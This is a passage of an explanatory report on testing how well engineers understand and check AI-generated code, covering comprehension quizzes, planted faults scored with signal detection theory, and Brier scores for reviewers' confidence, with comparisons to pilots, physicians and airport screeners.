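| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
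| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people who scored 86 per cent worked in nearly the same way as those who scored 39 per cent, but they also asked questions about the code after receiving it. This suggests that an engineer could let AI write the code and still understand it by spending a few more minutes asking about it. But the high-scoring group had only two people, and they may have been more curious or skilled to begin with. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to scores.

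Among the students using Copilot, those with higher comprehension scores switched from writing code to looking through it an average of 10.8 times, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. The higher scorers spent 8 per cent of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24 per cent for the lower scorers. Going back over the code may improve understanding, but people who already understand it also find it easier to revise.

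Asking for explanations does not always go with high scores. In the web game study, Balepur and colleagues grouped students by the type of request they made to the agent. The six students who asked it to explain the code had the lowest average score, 64 per cent. Perhaps they asked because they were confused. The highest-scoring group, which averaged 74 per cent, referred to specific pieces of code in their requests. Those who copied requirements from the instructions averaged 65 per cent.

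These findings are useful for designing training, but they can't replace a test. If an organisation counted follow-up questions instead, its engineers would soon ask them without reading the answers.

### Checking that the questions work

An examiner should try out the questions before relying on the scores. Balepur and colleagues gave 12 recall questions to two students who had not seen the code, to check whether people could guess the answers. The students got 38 per cent right, compared with about 50 per cent expected from random guessing, so the wording of the options was not giving the answers away.

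Questions can also reveal one another's answers. Shen and Tamkin split their quiz across several pages because they saw people in a pilot scrolling between questions for clues. In the sample test above, the question about replacing ">" with ">=" draws the engineer's attention to ties, so it should come on a later page than the tracing question.

People may also use AI during a test that is meant to be unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The problem stopped only when the team changed its recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Engineers whose managers will see the results have more reason to cheat than paid volunteers.

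The examiner also has to decide whether reviewers may see the code during the test. If they can, they may work out then what they did not understand during the review. Hiding the code makes some questions a test of memory, which is unfair to an engineer who could find the answer in seconds. A sensible compromise is to hide the code for recall questions and show it for the others with a short time limit. White and colleagues allowed two to three minutes for four questions, although the questions were too easy for the limit to matter much.

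### Grading free explanations

When reviewers explain code in their own words, they can't guess from a list of options, but someone has to grade what they write. Programming teachers have long used such questions, which they call "Explain in Plain English". In the course that Smith and Zilles studied, an explanation earned the mark only if it was correct, was clear enough to rule out contradictory readings, and gave the purpose of the code instead of going through it line by line.

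Qiao and colleagues instead scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 3 points if it correctly addressed every part of the question, 2 if it missed a minor detail, 1 if it contained something relevant but had a serious gap or error, and 0 if it was wrong or missing. A scale preserves more information but gives graders more opportunities to disagree.

Two people should therefore grade a sample independently. The simplest measure of their agreement, the share of answers on which they give the same grade, can be misleading when most answers pass. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

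κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 explanations and agree on 90. Chance alone would produce about 68 agreements at those pass rates, so Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. By convention, values above 0.6 count as substantial agreement. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) reports values of 0.80 and 0.83 for two researchers who sorted explanations into line-by-line descriptions, statements of purpose and wrong answers. Careful graders can evidently agree about short functions, but they may find it harder to agree about a change that spans twenty files.

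Smith and Zilles proposed a way to grade explanations of code automatically. A language model writes a function from the explanation without seeing the original code, and the examiner runs that function on a set of tests. If it passes them all, the explanation must have contained enough information to rebuild the code. Denny, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Code with a Purpose*, tried the idea in an introductory programming course.

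An engineer might explain the sample function by writing "It returns the newest price for each item." This doesn't specify which price to return when an item has two for the same day, so the model could write either ">" or ">=", and passing a test of that case would be a matter of luck. A good set of tests should expose this gap. The model can also be run several times, but when Smith and Zilles took a majority vote over five attempts, agreement with human graders stayed at 0.58.

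In most of the disagreements among the 6,380 answers, the method passed an explanation that people failed. For a function that computes an average, a student might write that it divides the sum of a list by its length. A model can turn this into working code, but the student may not have noticed that the result is an average. A capable model might also fill in details that the explanation left out.

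To identify line-by-line descriptions, Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o match each phrase of an explanation to the lines of code it described. They classified an explanation as line-by-line if it broke into many pieces that each matched a different line, and as a statement of purpose if it matched the code as a whole. These classifications agreed with human judgment in 81 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.61.

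An organisation could also have a model grade explanations directly, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), the best model's grades for 1,200 answers agreed closely with human grades, with a weighted kappa of 0.89. A structured marking scheme improved agreement for every model, and agreement was highest on the simplest questions. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), however, the grades 18 models gave to programming assignments mostly agreed with one another but much less with teachers' grades. An organisation that uses several models as graders would therefore still need to check a sample of their grades against human ones.

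Follow-up questions help when a written answer is too short or vague to grade. *The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes an AI examiner that holds a conversation and grades each reply by its structure: one fact, several unconnected facts, or facts joined into an argument. The paper presents this as more objective than judging meaning. But a reviewer's argument can be well structured and still wrong, so someone still has to check the content. The most useful follow-up is often "Which line makes that happen?", because the answer is easy to check.

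### Stopping the work to ask questions

Answers to questions asked at the end of a review depend partly on memory. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators can ask questions during the work to measure situation awareness, which has three levels: noticing what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), developed by the engineer Mica Endsley in the 1980s, the experimenter freezes a simulation, hides the displays, asks questions at all three levels, and then resumes the simulation.

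In one flight-simulator experiment, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 written questions during six freezes at fixed points, turning away from the instruments each time. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* instead recommends freezing at random times, which makes the technique more sensitive than saving the questions for the end. It also advises asking only questions that are relevant to the task and have a clearly right or wrong answer. *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, a 1995 conference volume edited by Garland and Endsley, records how researchers have adapted the approach to other settings, including nuclear control rooms.

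*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 earlier reviews to compare 38 ways of measuring situation awareness. Techniques based on factual questions, especially SAGAT, had the most evidence that they measure what they should. Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice, though they note it can be awkward to use.

High self-ratings of situation awareness are a poor substitute for correct answers in the cockpit too. Self-ratings are much easier to collect, but operators can't account for what they failed to notice, and a good outcome may lead them to overrate their awareness. Endsley's company, SA Technologies, lists her 2020 meta-analysis comparing objective and subjective measures, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness*.

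In a code review, the screen could go blank at a random moment and then show three questions. For the merged file, the questions might be which files the change touches, why the newer version is right, and what will happen the next time another program requests the old address. The interruption would annoy engineers, so the method suits a training session or an occasional sample better than everyday work. A low score also means less for an engineer than for a pilot, because an engineer can reread the code, while a pilot has to keep a changing situation in mind.

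### Telling an explanation from a repeated summary

Programming teachers reward statements of purpose because students who only follow the code line by line seldom produce them. When teachers developed their marking schemes, they did not have to account for assistants, whose summaries provide such statements. An engineer who writes that the sample function "finds the newest price for every item" would probably satisfy a teacher but may never have looked at the code.

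Repeating the summary's mistakes is better evidence that an engineer relied on it than repeating its wording. If the summary wrongly says that the function sorts the updates and the engineer says so too, the engineer has probably relied on the summary. Wording is inconclusive because an engineer who understood the function may reuse a good phrase from the summary, and one who did not can easily rephrase it.

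A more dependable method is to measure how many of the questions people can answer from the summary alone. The examiner gives the summary and the questions to a few colleagues who have not seen the code. If they get 6 of 10 questions right on average, a reviewer who gets 7 right has shown little sign of having read the code. The examiner can drop the questions that the colleagues answered easily and grade reviewers on the rest.

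The best questions are about details the summary leaves out. An engineer who says, without prompting, that the function keeps the first of two prices for the same day can't have learned this from the summary. If the engineer doesn't mention it, the examiner can ask about it, at first with the code hidden. An engineer who can answer only after seeing the code is able to understand the function but may not have understood it before approving it.

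The engineer may also be repeating an answer they got by asking the assistant about ties during the review. The examiner therefore needs a record of everything the assistant wrote in that session and should ask at least some questions about points the assistant never covered.

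## Planting errors and counting what reviewers catch

Questions about a change tell the engineer where to look, which an ordinary review doesn't do. To find out whether reviewers notice faults without such hints, an organisation can mix items containing known faults with sound ones in the material under review, then count how many of the faulty items the reviewers reject. The reviewers do their normal job, and the organisation has an answer key, which it seldom has for real work.

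### Choosing and inserting the faults

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose several types of fault, preferably ones that the AI system has produced before.
2. Insert each fault into a copy of a real output so that nothing on the surface gives it away. Code should still run and pass the usual tests, and the accompanying summary should read as it normally would.
3. Have a second person confirm that each planted fault is a real fault and that the sound items contain none they can find.
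4. Mix faulty and sound items in random order, and keep the list of faults away from the reviewers.
5. Record each verdict, with the reason for every rejection.
6. Restore the original of every altered item before anyone uses it, and check the result against the list. Otherwise a fault that a reviewer approved goes into the product.

The examiner could plant a fault of this kind in the function from the previous section, which finds each item's latest price. The function stores each item's price in position 0 and its day in position 1, and compares each new day with the stored day. If the examiner changes the index in that comparison from 1 to 0, the function compares the new day with the stored price instead. When day numbers are in the hundreds and prices are below ten, the new day is always larger, so the function keeps whichever update comes last in the list. Tests that supply updates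 in date order still pass. The function returns a wrong price only when an older update follows a newer one, and only a reviewer who knows what the two positions hold is likely to see why.

The third step matters because some alterations are not faults, and a reviewer who approves one of these has not missed anything. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examines mutations, which are small deliberate changes to code, that language models made and automated tests failed to catch. Some only renamed a variable, reached the same result in a different way, or altered a line that never runs. Others produced wrong results only for inputs that the task had ruled out. One case was ambiguous because the task was to merge three dictionaries, with no rule for which value to keep when the same key appeared twice. Changing ">" to ">=" in the price function would also be ambiguous, unless the specification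 settles which of two same-day prices counts.

Small local changes are the easiest to plant. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with AI-written code that contained both injected bugs and bugs the model had made itself, and most of the injected bugs were small near-misses of the kind students meet in practice. Larger errors, such as well-written code that solves the wrong problem, take more work to plant. A test without any omits a kind of failure that reviewers need to catch.

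### Separating sensitivity from response bias

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault, so the number of faults caught is not enough by itself. Signal detection theory scores the verdicts on faulty and sound items separately, and Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects.

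Suppose two reviewers each see 200 items, 20 of them faulty, and each approves 175. The first rejects 16 faulty items and 9 sound ones. The second rejects 5 faulty items and 20 sound ones. Both approve 87.5 per cent of the items, but the first lets 4 faulty items through and the second 15. The second reviewer is right about 165 items, fewer than the 180 that someone would get right by approving everything unread.

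The theory assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion varies from item to item along a bell curve, with a higher average for faulty items than for sound ones, and the reviewer rejects anything above a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. Both follow from the two rates:

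*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 16/20 = 80% | 5/20 = 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 9/180 = 5% | 20/180 = 11.1% |
| *z*(hit rate) | 0.84 | −0.67 |
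| *z*(false-alarm rate) | −1.64 | −1.22 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | about 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Response bias, *c* | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Approval rate | 87.5% | 87.5% |

A *d′* of 0 means a reviewer rejects faulty and sound items at the same rate, and the second reviewer is not far above that. A positive *c* means a reviewer leans towards approval, but the second reviewer's 0.95 is easy to misread, because this reviewer rejects sound items more than twice as often as the first. The value is high because the two bell curves overlap almost completely, so this reviewer's threshold must be above both averages for only 25 items to be rejected in all. The first reviewer's threshold lies between the averages.

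Leaning towards approval is not a failing in itself, either. If one item in ten is faulty, the first reviewer would make the fewest mistakes with a *c* of about 0.9. A *c* of 0 would be right if missing a fault were nine times as bad as rejecting a sound item.

The formulas assume that suspicion varies as much for faulty items as for sound ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the same assumption in a model of how people respond to AI advice, but it counts accepting correct advice as a hit, so published values can't be safely compared without checking their definitions. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses *A′*, which does not depend on bell curves. *A′* is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It is 0.93 for the first reviewer and 0.68 for the second, so the first reviewer still ranks higher without the assumption of equal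 variation.

An assistant can change a reviewer's bias without changing their sensitivity. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an AI recommendation changes how much evidence people require before they decide, while tools that help people weigh hypotheses leave that threshold about the same as it is without AI. If the first reviewer's *c* rose from 0.40 to 0.95 with no change in *d′*, they would look more productive in the records because they would approve about 185 items instead of 175, but they would catch only about 12 of the 20 faults instead of 16.

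Twenty faults give only rough estimates. The first reviewer caught 16 of them, but their long-run hit rate could be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and their *d′* from about 1.8 to 3.2. The second reviewer's *d′* could be between about −0.1 and 1.2, which includes pure guessing. The gap between these two is too wide to be chance, but most reviewers will be closer together. Reliably distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of faults from one who catches 60 per cent takes about 80 faults for each. More sound items would help little, because 180 are already enough to estimate the false-alarm rate fairly well.

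### Faults in familiar and unfamiliar code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) used planted errors to compare how well people understood code they had written, code they had produced with AI, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The study used a crossover design, in which each person took part in all three conditions, so the comparison does not depend on who was assigned to which group.

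The study used three short Java tasks: removing the final line break from a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant solved one task unaided and one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. Their solutions had to pass a set of tests. Participants believed the study was about code quality and efficiency, so they had no reason to memorise the code.

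The experimenter then altered the programs by hand, for example by adding one to a number, reversing a condition, changing a plus to a minus, or turning an "else if" into an "if". The altered code still compiled. Participants looked for four faults in each of their own two programs and five in the unseen one, so that they could not rely on a fixed total.

| | Self-written code | Code produced with AI | Unseen code |
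|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time on the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Wrong markings, as a share of all markings | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Oertel and colleagues tested for differences in the time per fault, which combines speed with the number of faults found. All three differences were significant, but the difference between self-written and AI-produced code was only just significant (p = 0.043), while the difference between AI-produced and unseen code was much clearer (p < 0.001). They did not separately test the shares of faults found. Participants found 124 of 140 faults in their own code and 112 of 140 in the code they had produced with AI, and this difference could be partly due to chance.

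Memory explained part of the advantage of self-written code. Participants attributed 59 per cent of the faults they found in their own code to remembering the original, compared with 34 per cent for AI-produced code. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign can notice that it has been changed to a minus sign without knowing what the line is for. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension.

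Before the search, 33 participants rated their understanding of both programs from 1 to 5. Eighteen gave both the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher and 3 rated the AI-produced code higher. The ratings were somewhat informative, since each additional point was associated with about 20 per cent less time per fault (p = 0.041). But more than half of the participants rated the two programs equally, even though on average they took longer to find faults in one of them.

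An engineer reviewing a change that an AI agent made without supervision is closer to the unseen condition than to the other two. In that condition, participants missed a third of the faults, even though each program was a single method, they had the task description in front of them, and they knew faults were present. Writing prompts and fitting the answers together evidently taught participants who used the assistant something about the code, though those who relied on it most learned less. Participants whose solutions contained more of the AI's lines, or who pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault. The assistant was a small model, Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, so participants probably had to help it more than they would a current agent.

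### Professionals given wrong advice

An examiner can also plant the error in the assistant's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this kind, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise AI output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

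Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. Both groups received good advice on three of the six cases, so if the whole difference came from the other three, scores on those were about 28 points lower. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70 per cent of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group may never have read the advice.

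The trial had no untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the training helped. A study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, found that wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists less often. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the figure dropped to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced ones and 45.5 per cent for the most experienced.

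Experience more than doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but the most experienced group was still wrong more than half the time. Neither study compares these results with the same doctors' answers to the same cases without advice, so we cannot tell which doctors could have reached the right diagnosis but deferred to the AI and which could not have reached it.

### Fake threats at airport checkpoints

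Airports plant errors in live work through threat image projection, in which software adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The European Union's aviation security rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as they stood in January 2020, forbid any sign that a fake is coming. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals the fake. If the screener raises an alarm when there was no fake, a message reports that too, so the screener knows to take the alarm seriously. Airports can set the percentage of fakes, and the system must store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

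The message also keeps the screener from treating a fake as a real threat. A company that plants faults in code could reveal each one right after the reviewer's verdict, so that nobody uses the altered code. But reviewers would then learn what planted faults look like.

Screeners have already learned this to some extent. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 professional screeners rate 600 such images from a European airport. The screeners judged 34 per cent of them unrealistic, in some cases because the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65 per cent of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8 per cent of the images of bags, where there is more clutter to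 hide a threat among.

Screeners at that airport caught 88 per cent of the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this figure probably overestimates the share of real threats screeners would catch, since unrealistic fakes should be easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more fakes also do better on a certification test. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate have to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. But a hit rate alone has the weakness described earlier, because a screener who stopped every bag would score 100 per cent.

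An organisation can check its planted faults in the same way, by asking a few engineers who are not being tested to distinguish them from faults that arose naturally. If the engineers can do this from the formatting, the edit history or a mismatch with the summary, the reviewers can too.

### Rare faults and how many to plant

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, as Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task, and trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to the effect. Players of an airport-scanning game found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared in less than 0.15 per cent, according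 to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Much of this seems to be a change in bias. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets become rare, people make fewer hits but also fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) likewise analyses the effect as a shift in the response criterion. The shift can be reasonable. If only 1 item in 100 were faulty, the first reviewer in the example above would make the fewest mistakes overall by rejecting so few items that they caught just over a quarter of the faults, though this would be a poor policy wherever missing a fault has serious consequences.

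A newer explanation is that people's minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10 or 50 per cent of the searches. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the rarity effect in most of their analyses. On either explanation, a reviewer may miss a rare fault that they would have understood. But the evidence comes from searching images, and the effect may be larger or smaller for people who read code or prose.

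Planting faults also changes the performance it is supposed to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a similar search task, extra searches with planted targets helped people find the real ones. In one experiment, 80 per cent of the planted targets were of one kind and 20 per cent of another. Detection of real targets rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent for the kind planted more often, but only from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent for the other, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Reviewers who often meet planted off-by-one errors may therefore get better at finding those errors but improve little at finding others.

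The benefit has limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in an earlier study, and only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, but it also raised false alarms. In a comparison of breast-screening procedures, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

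The number of faults to plant therefore depends on the purpose. If 1 change in 100 carries a planted fault, an engineer who reviews 40 changes a day will take 50 working days to see 20 faults. If 1 in 10 does, five days are enough, but the engineer will soon expect faults and look harder than usual. One solution is to run two tests. A short session with many faults gives an estimate of each reviewer's sensitivity, and a few faults scattered through ordinary work show how many the department catches in practice. At the 1-in-100 rate, ten engineers who each review 40 changes a day would see 80 faults in 20 working days, enough to estimate the department's hit rate to within about nine percentage points. Both tests should vary the types of fault.

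### What a caught or missed fault reveals

Even well-hidden planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. Software testing research often uses mutations in place of natural bugs, although the two match imperfectly and the match depends on the context. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) therefore treats its 95 mutations as controlled tests of detection and uses five historical bugs as limited evidence about natural faults. An organisation can also plant some faults that its reviewers once missed. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the invented faults and 50 per cent of the historical ones, the 50 per cent figure is the better guide to their everyday work.

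Knowing about the test may also change how reviewers behave. Some will read more carefully, which is welcome, but their results may not hold after the planting stops. Others will look for signs of planting instead of reading the code. If every planted fault is a single altered character, a reviewer can do well by scanning for odd characters and ignoring the design.

A reviewer can also catch a fault without understanding the output. Experienced programmers can recognise a loop that runs once too often without knowing what the program is for. Reviewers also reject some faulty items by luck. The second reviewer in the example rejected 11 per cent of the sound items, and at that rate would have rejected about two of the 20 faulty ones without noticing anything wrong. A rejection should therefore count as a hit only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault, and as evidence of understanding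 only if they can also explain what would go wrong. For the altered price function, they would have to explain that a late update could bring back an old price.

Rejections of items believed to be sound also need checking, because the reviewer may have found a real fault that everyone else missed. Counting these rejections as false alarms would lower the scores of the most perceptive reviewers.

When a reviewer misses a fault, the examiner can show them the item again and tell them it contains one. If an engineer then finds the fault in the price function within a minute, they were probably inattentive or too trusting the first time. If they still cannot find it, they probably do not understand the function.

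## Scoring how well reviewers' confidence matches the facts

An engineer who approves the altered price function may be certain that it is sound, or may suspect a fault and approve it anyway because the queue is long. Both cases add one to a count of missed faults. To tell them apart, an organisation can ask reviewers to give, with each verdict, the probability from 0 to 100 per cent that the item is sound. Unlike a rating of general understanding, this estimate concerns a single item, and someone can later compare it with the facts.

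The examiner should define "sound" in advance, for example as having no fault that an independent expert can find. Reviewers should give the probability that an item is sound even when they reject it, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of a fault enters 20. Otherwise an entry of 80 could mean that the reviewer thinks the item is probably sound or probably faulty.

The organisation already knows where the planted errors are, but for ordinary work someone has to check a random sample of approved items thoroughly. If the organisation counts only the faults that are discovered without such a check, it will record items with undiscovered faults as sound, and overconfident reviewers will score too well.

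### The Brier score and its parts

The usual way to score such probabilities is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. For each item, let *p* be the stated probability that it is sound, and let *o* be 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty. Then:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)² over all items

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a reviewer gives that an item is sound and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the item is sound and 0 if it is faulty. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A reviewer who says an item is 90 per cent likely to be sound scores 0.01 on that item if it is sound and 0.81 if it is faulty.

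Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, judge the same 100 items, of which 90 are sound. Ana gives every item a 90 per cent chance of being sound. Ben gives 80 items a 100 per cent chance, and all 80 are sound. He gives the other 20 a 50 per cent chance, and 10 of them are sound. Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, because at every probability they use, the share of sound items equals that probability. But Ana's Brier score is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09, while Ben's is (80 × 0 + 20 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.05.

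Murphy showed where such a difference comes from in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which splits the score into three parts. Group the *N* items by the probability the reviewer gave. In group *k*, let *n*ₖ be the number of items, *p*ₖ the stated probability and *s*ₖ the share that are sound. Let *s* be the share of sound items overall. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

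calibration error = (1/*N*) × sum of *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *s*ₖ)²

resolution = (1/*N*) × sum of *n*ₖ(*s*ₖ − *s*)²

base uncertainty = *s*(1 − *s*)

Calibration error is the gap between the probabilities a reviewer gives and how often the items are sound. Resolution is high when the reviewer gives different probabilities to groups of items that differ in how often they are sound. Base uncertainty depends only on the mix of sound and unsound items, so the reviewer can't change it. The table adds Carl and Dora. Carl doubts the same 20 items as Ben, but gives them 40 per cent and the rest 70 per cent. Dora gives every item 100 per cent.

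| Reviewer | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Carl | 0.074 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.124 |
| Dora | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Carl has the worst score but knows as much as Ben about which items to doubt. An examiner who noticed his habit could read his "70" as 100 and his "40" as 50, which would lower his score to 0.05. No such correction would help Ana. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical adjustment can always repair calibration but cannot improve resolution.

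Calibration alone therefore does not show understanding. Ana could have learned from last month's figures that nine items in ten are sound, and given her ratings without opening any. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the same point about weather, noting that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to carry any information. Ben's ratings are much more useful in practice, because a colleague who rechecks the 20 items he doubted will cover all 10 faults. Ana's ratings don't show which items to recheck, and 20 picked at random would contain about two faults.

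Resolution is better evidence of understanding, though still not proof. A reviewer who has noticed that long changes are more often faulty could give them lower probabilities without reading them, so the examiner should ask the reviewer to explain some of the low probabilities.

Brier scores are also hard to compare across different sets of items. A score of 0.10 would be good in a test session where half the items are faulty, because base uncertainty there is 0.25, but in the example above Dora gets 0.10 by trusting every item.

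### Judging whether an AI system's answer is right

Researchers who study confidence often report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, Ana's AUC for telling sound items from faulty ones is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.94.

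Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o, each with the model's usual explanation. Each person estimated the probability that the model's answer was right for 40 questions. The team measured the model's confidence from its internal probabilities, which the participants could not see. The questions ranged from easy to hard for the models, which got between 50 and 63 per cent of them right.

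The models' internal confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People did worse, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest. The models' explanations did not convey the internal confidence that would have helped people judge which answers to doubt.

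In a second experiment, with 179 people, the team varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than with "I am sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave only the answer and the model's confidence.

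Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and found that people's calibration and AUC both improved. They selected these cases from existing data, so the experiment did not test an assistant that always matches its wording to its confidence. Even in the matched cases, people did not answer more questions correctly, because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answer. The improvement would still be useful to a reviewer, since a person who can't correct an item can pass it to someone who can.

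These participants mostly knew little about the questions, and the models are long out of date. But programmers judging code had similar trouble in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). The study asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are lines of code stating a condition that must hold at that point. They judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions rightly but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment. Poor explanations cut the odds of a right judgment by about 40 per cent while making the programmers more confident. Their confidence was therefore least informative on the faulty assertions, where an organisation most needs it to be reliable.

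Other recent work also finds only a small gap between people's ratings of correct and incorrect answers. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) gave correct chatbot answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Few explanations have helped people tell the two apart, though better ones might. Of the explanation formats tested in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), only one led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more incorrect ones than when they saw the solution alone.

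### Confidence in one's own AI-assisted answers

Testers can also ask reviewers how likely their own verdicts are to be right. Someone who gives an item a 20 per cent chance of being sound and rejects it is 80 per cent confident in the rejection. This tests a slightly different skill, because a reviewer may be good at spotting faults and still not know which of their verdicts are wrong.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, studied this with 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In their first study, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. They rated their confidence after every answer and at the end estimated how many they had got right. They averaged 13.0 and guessed 16.5. The second study added a group without AI and promised everyone a small bonus for an accurate estimate:

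| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Correct answers, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
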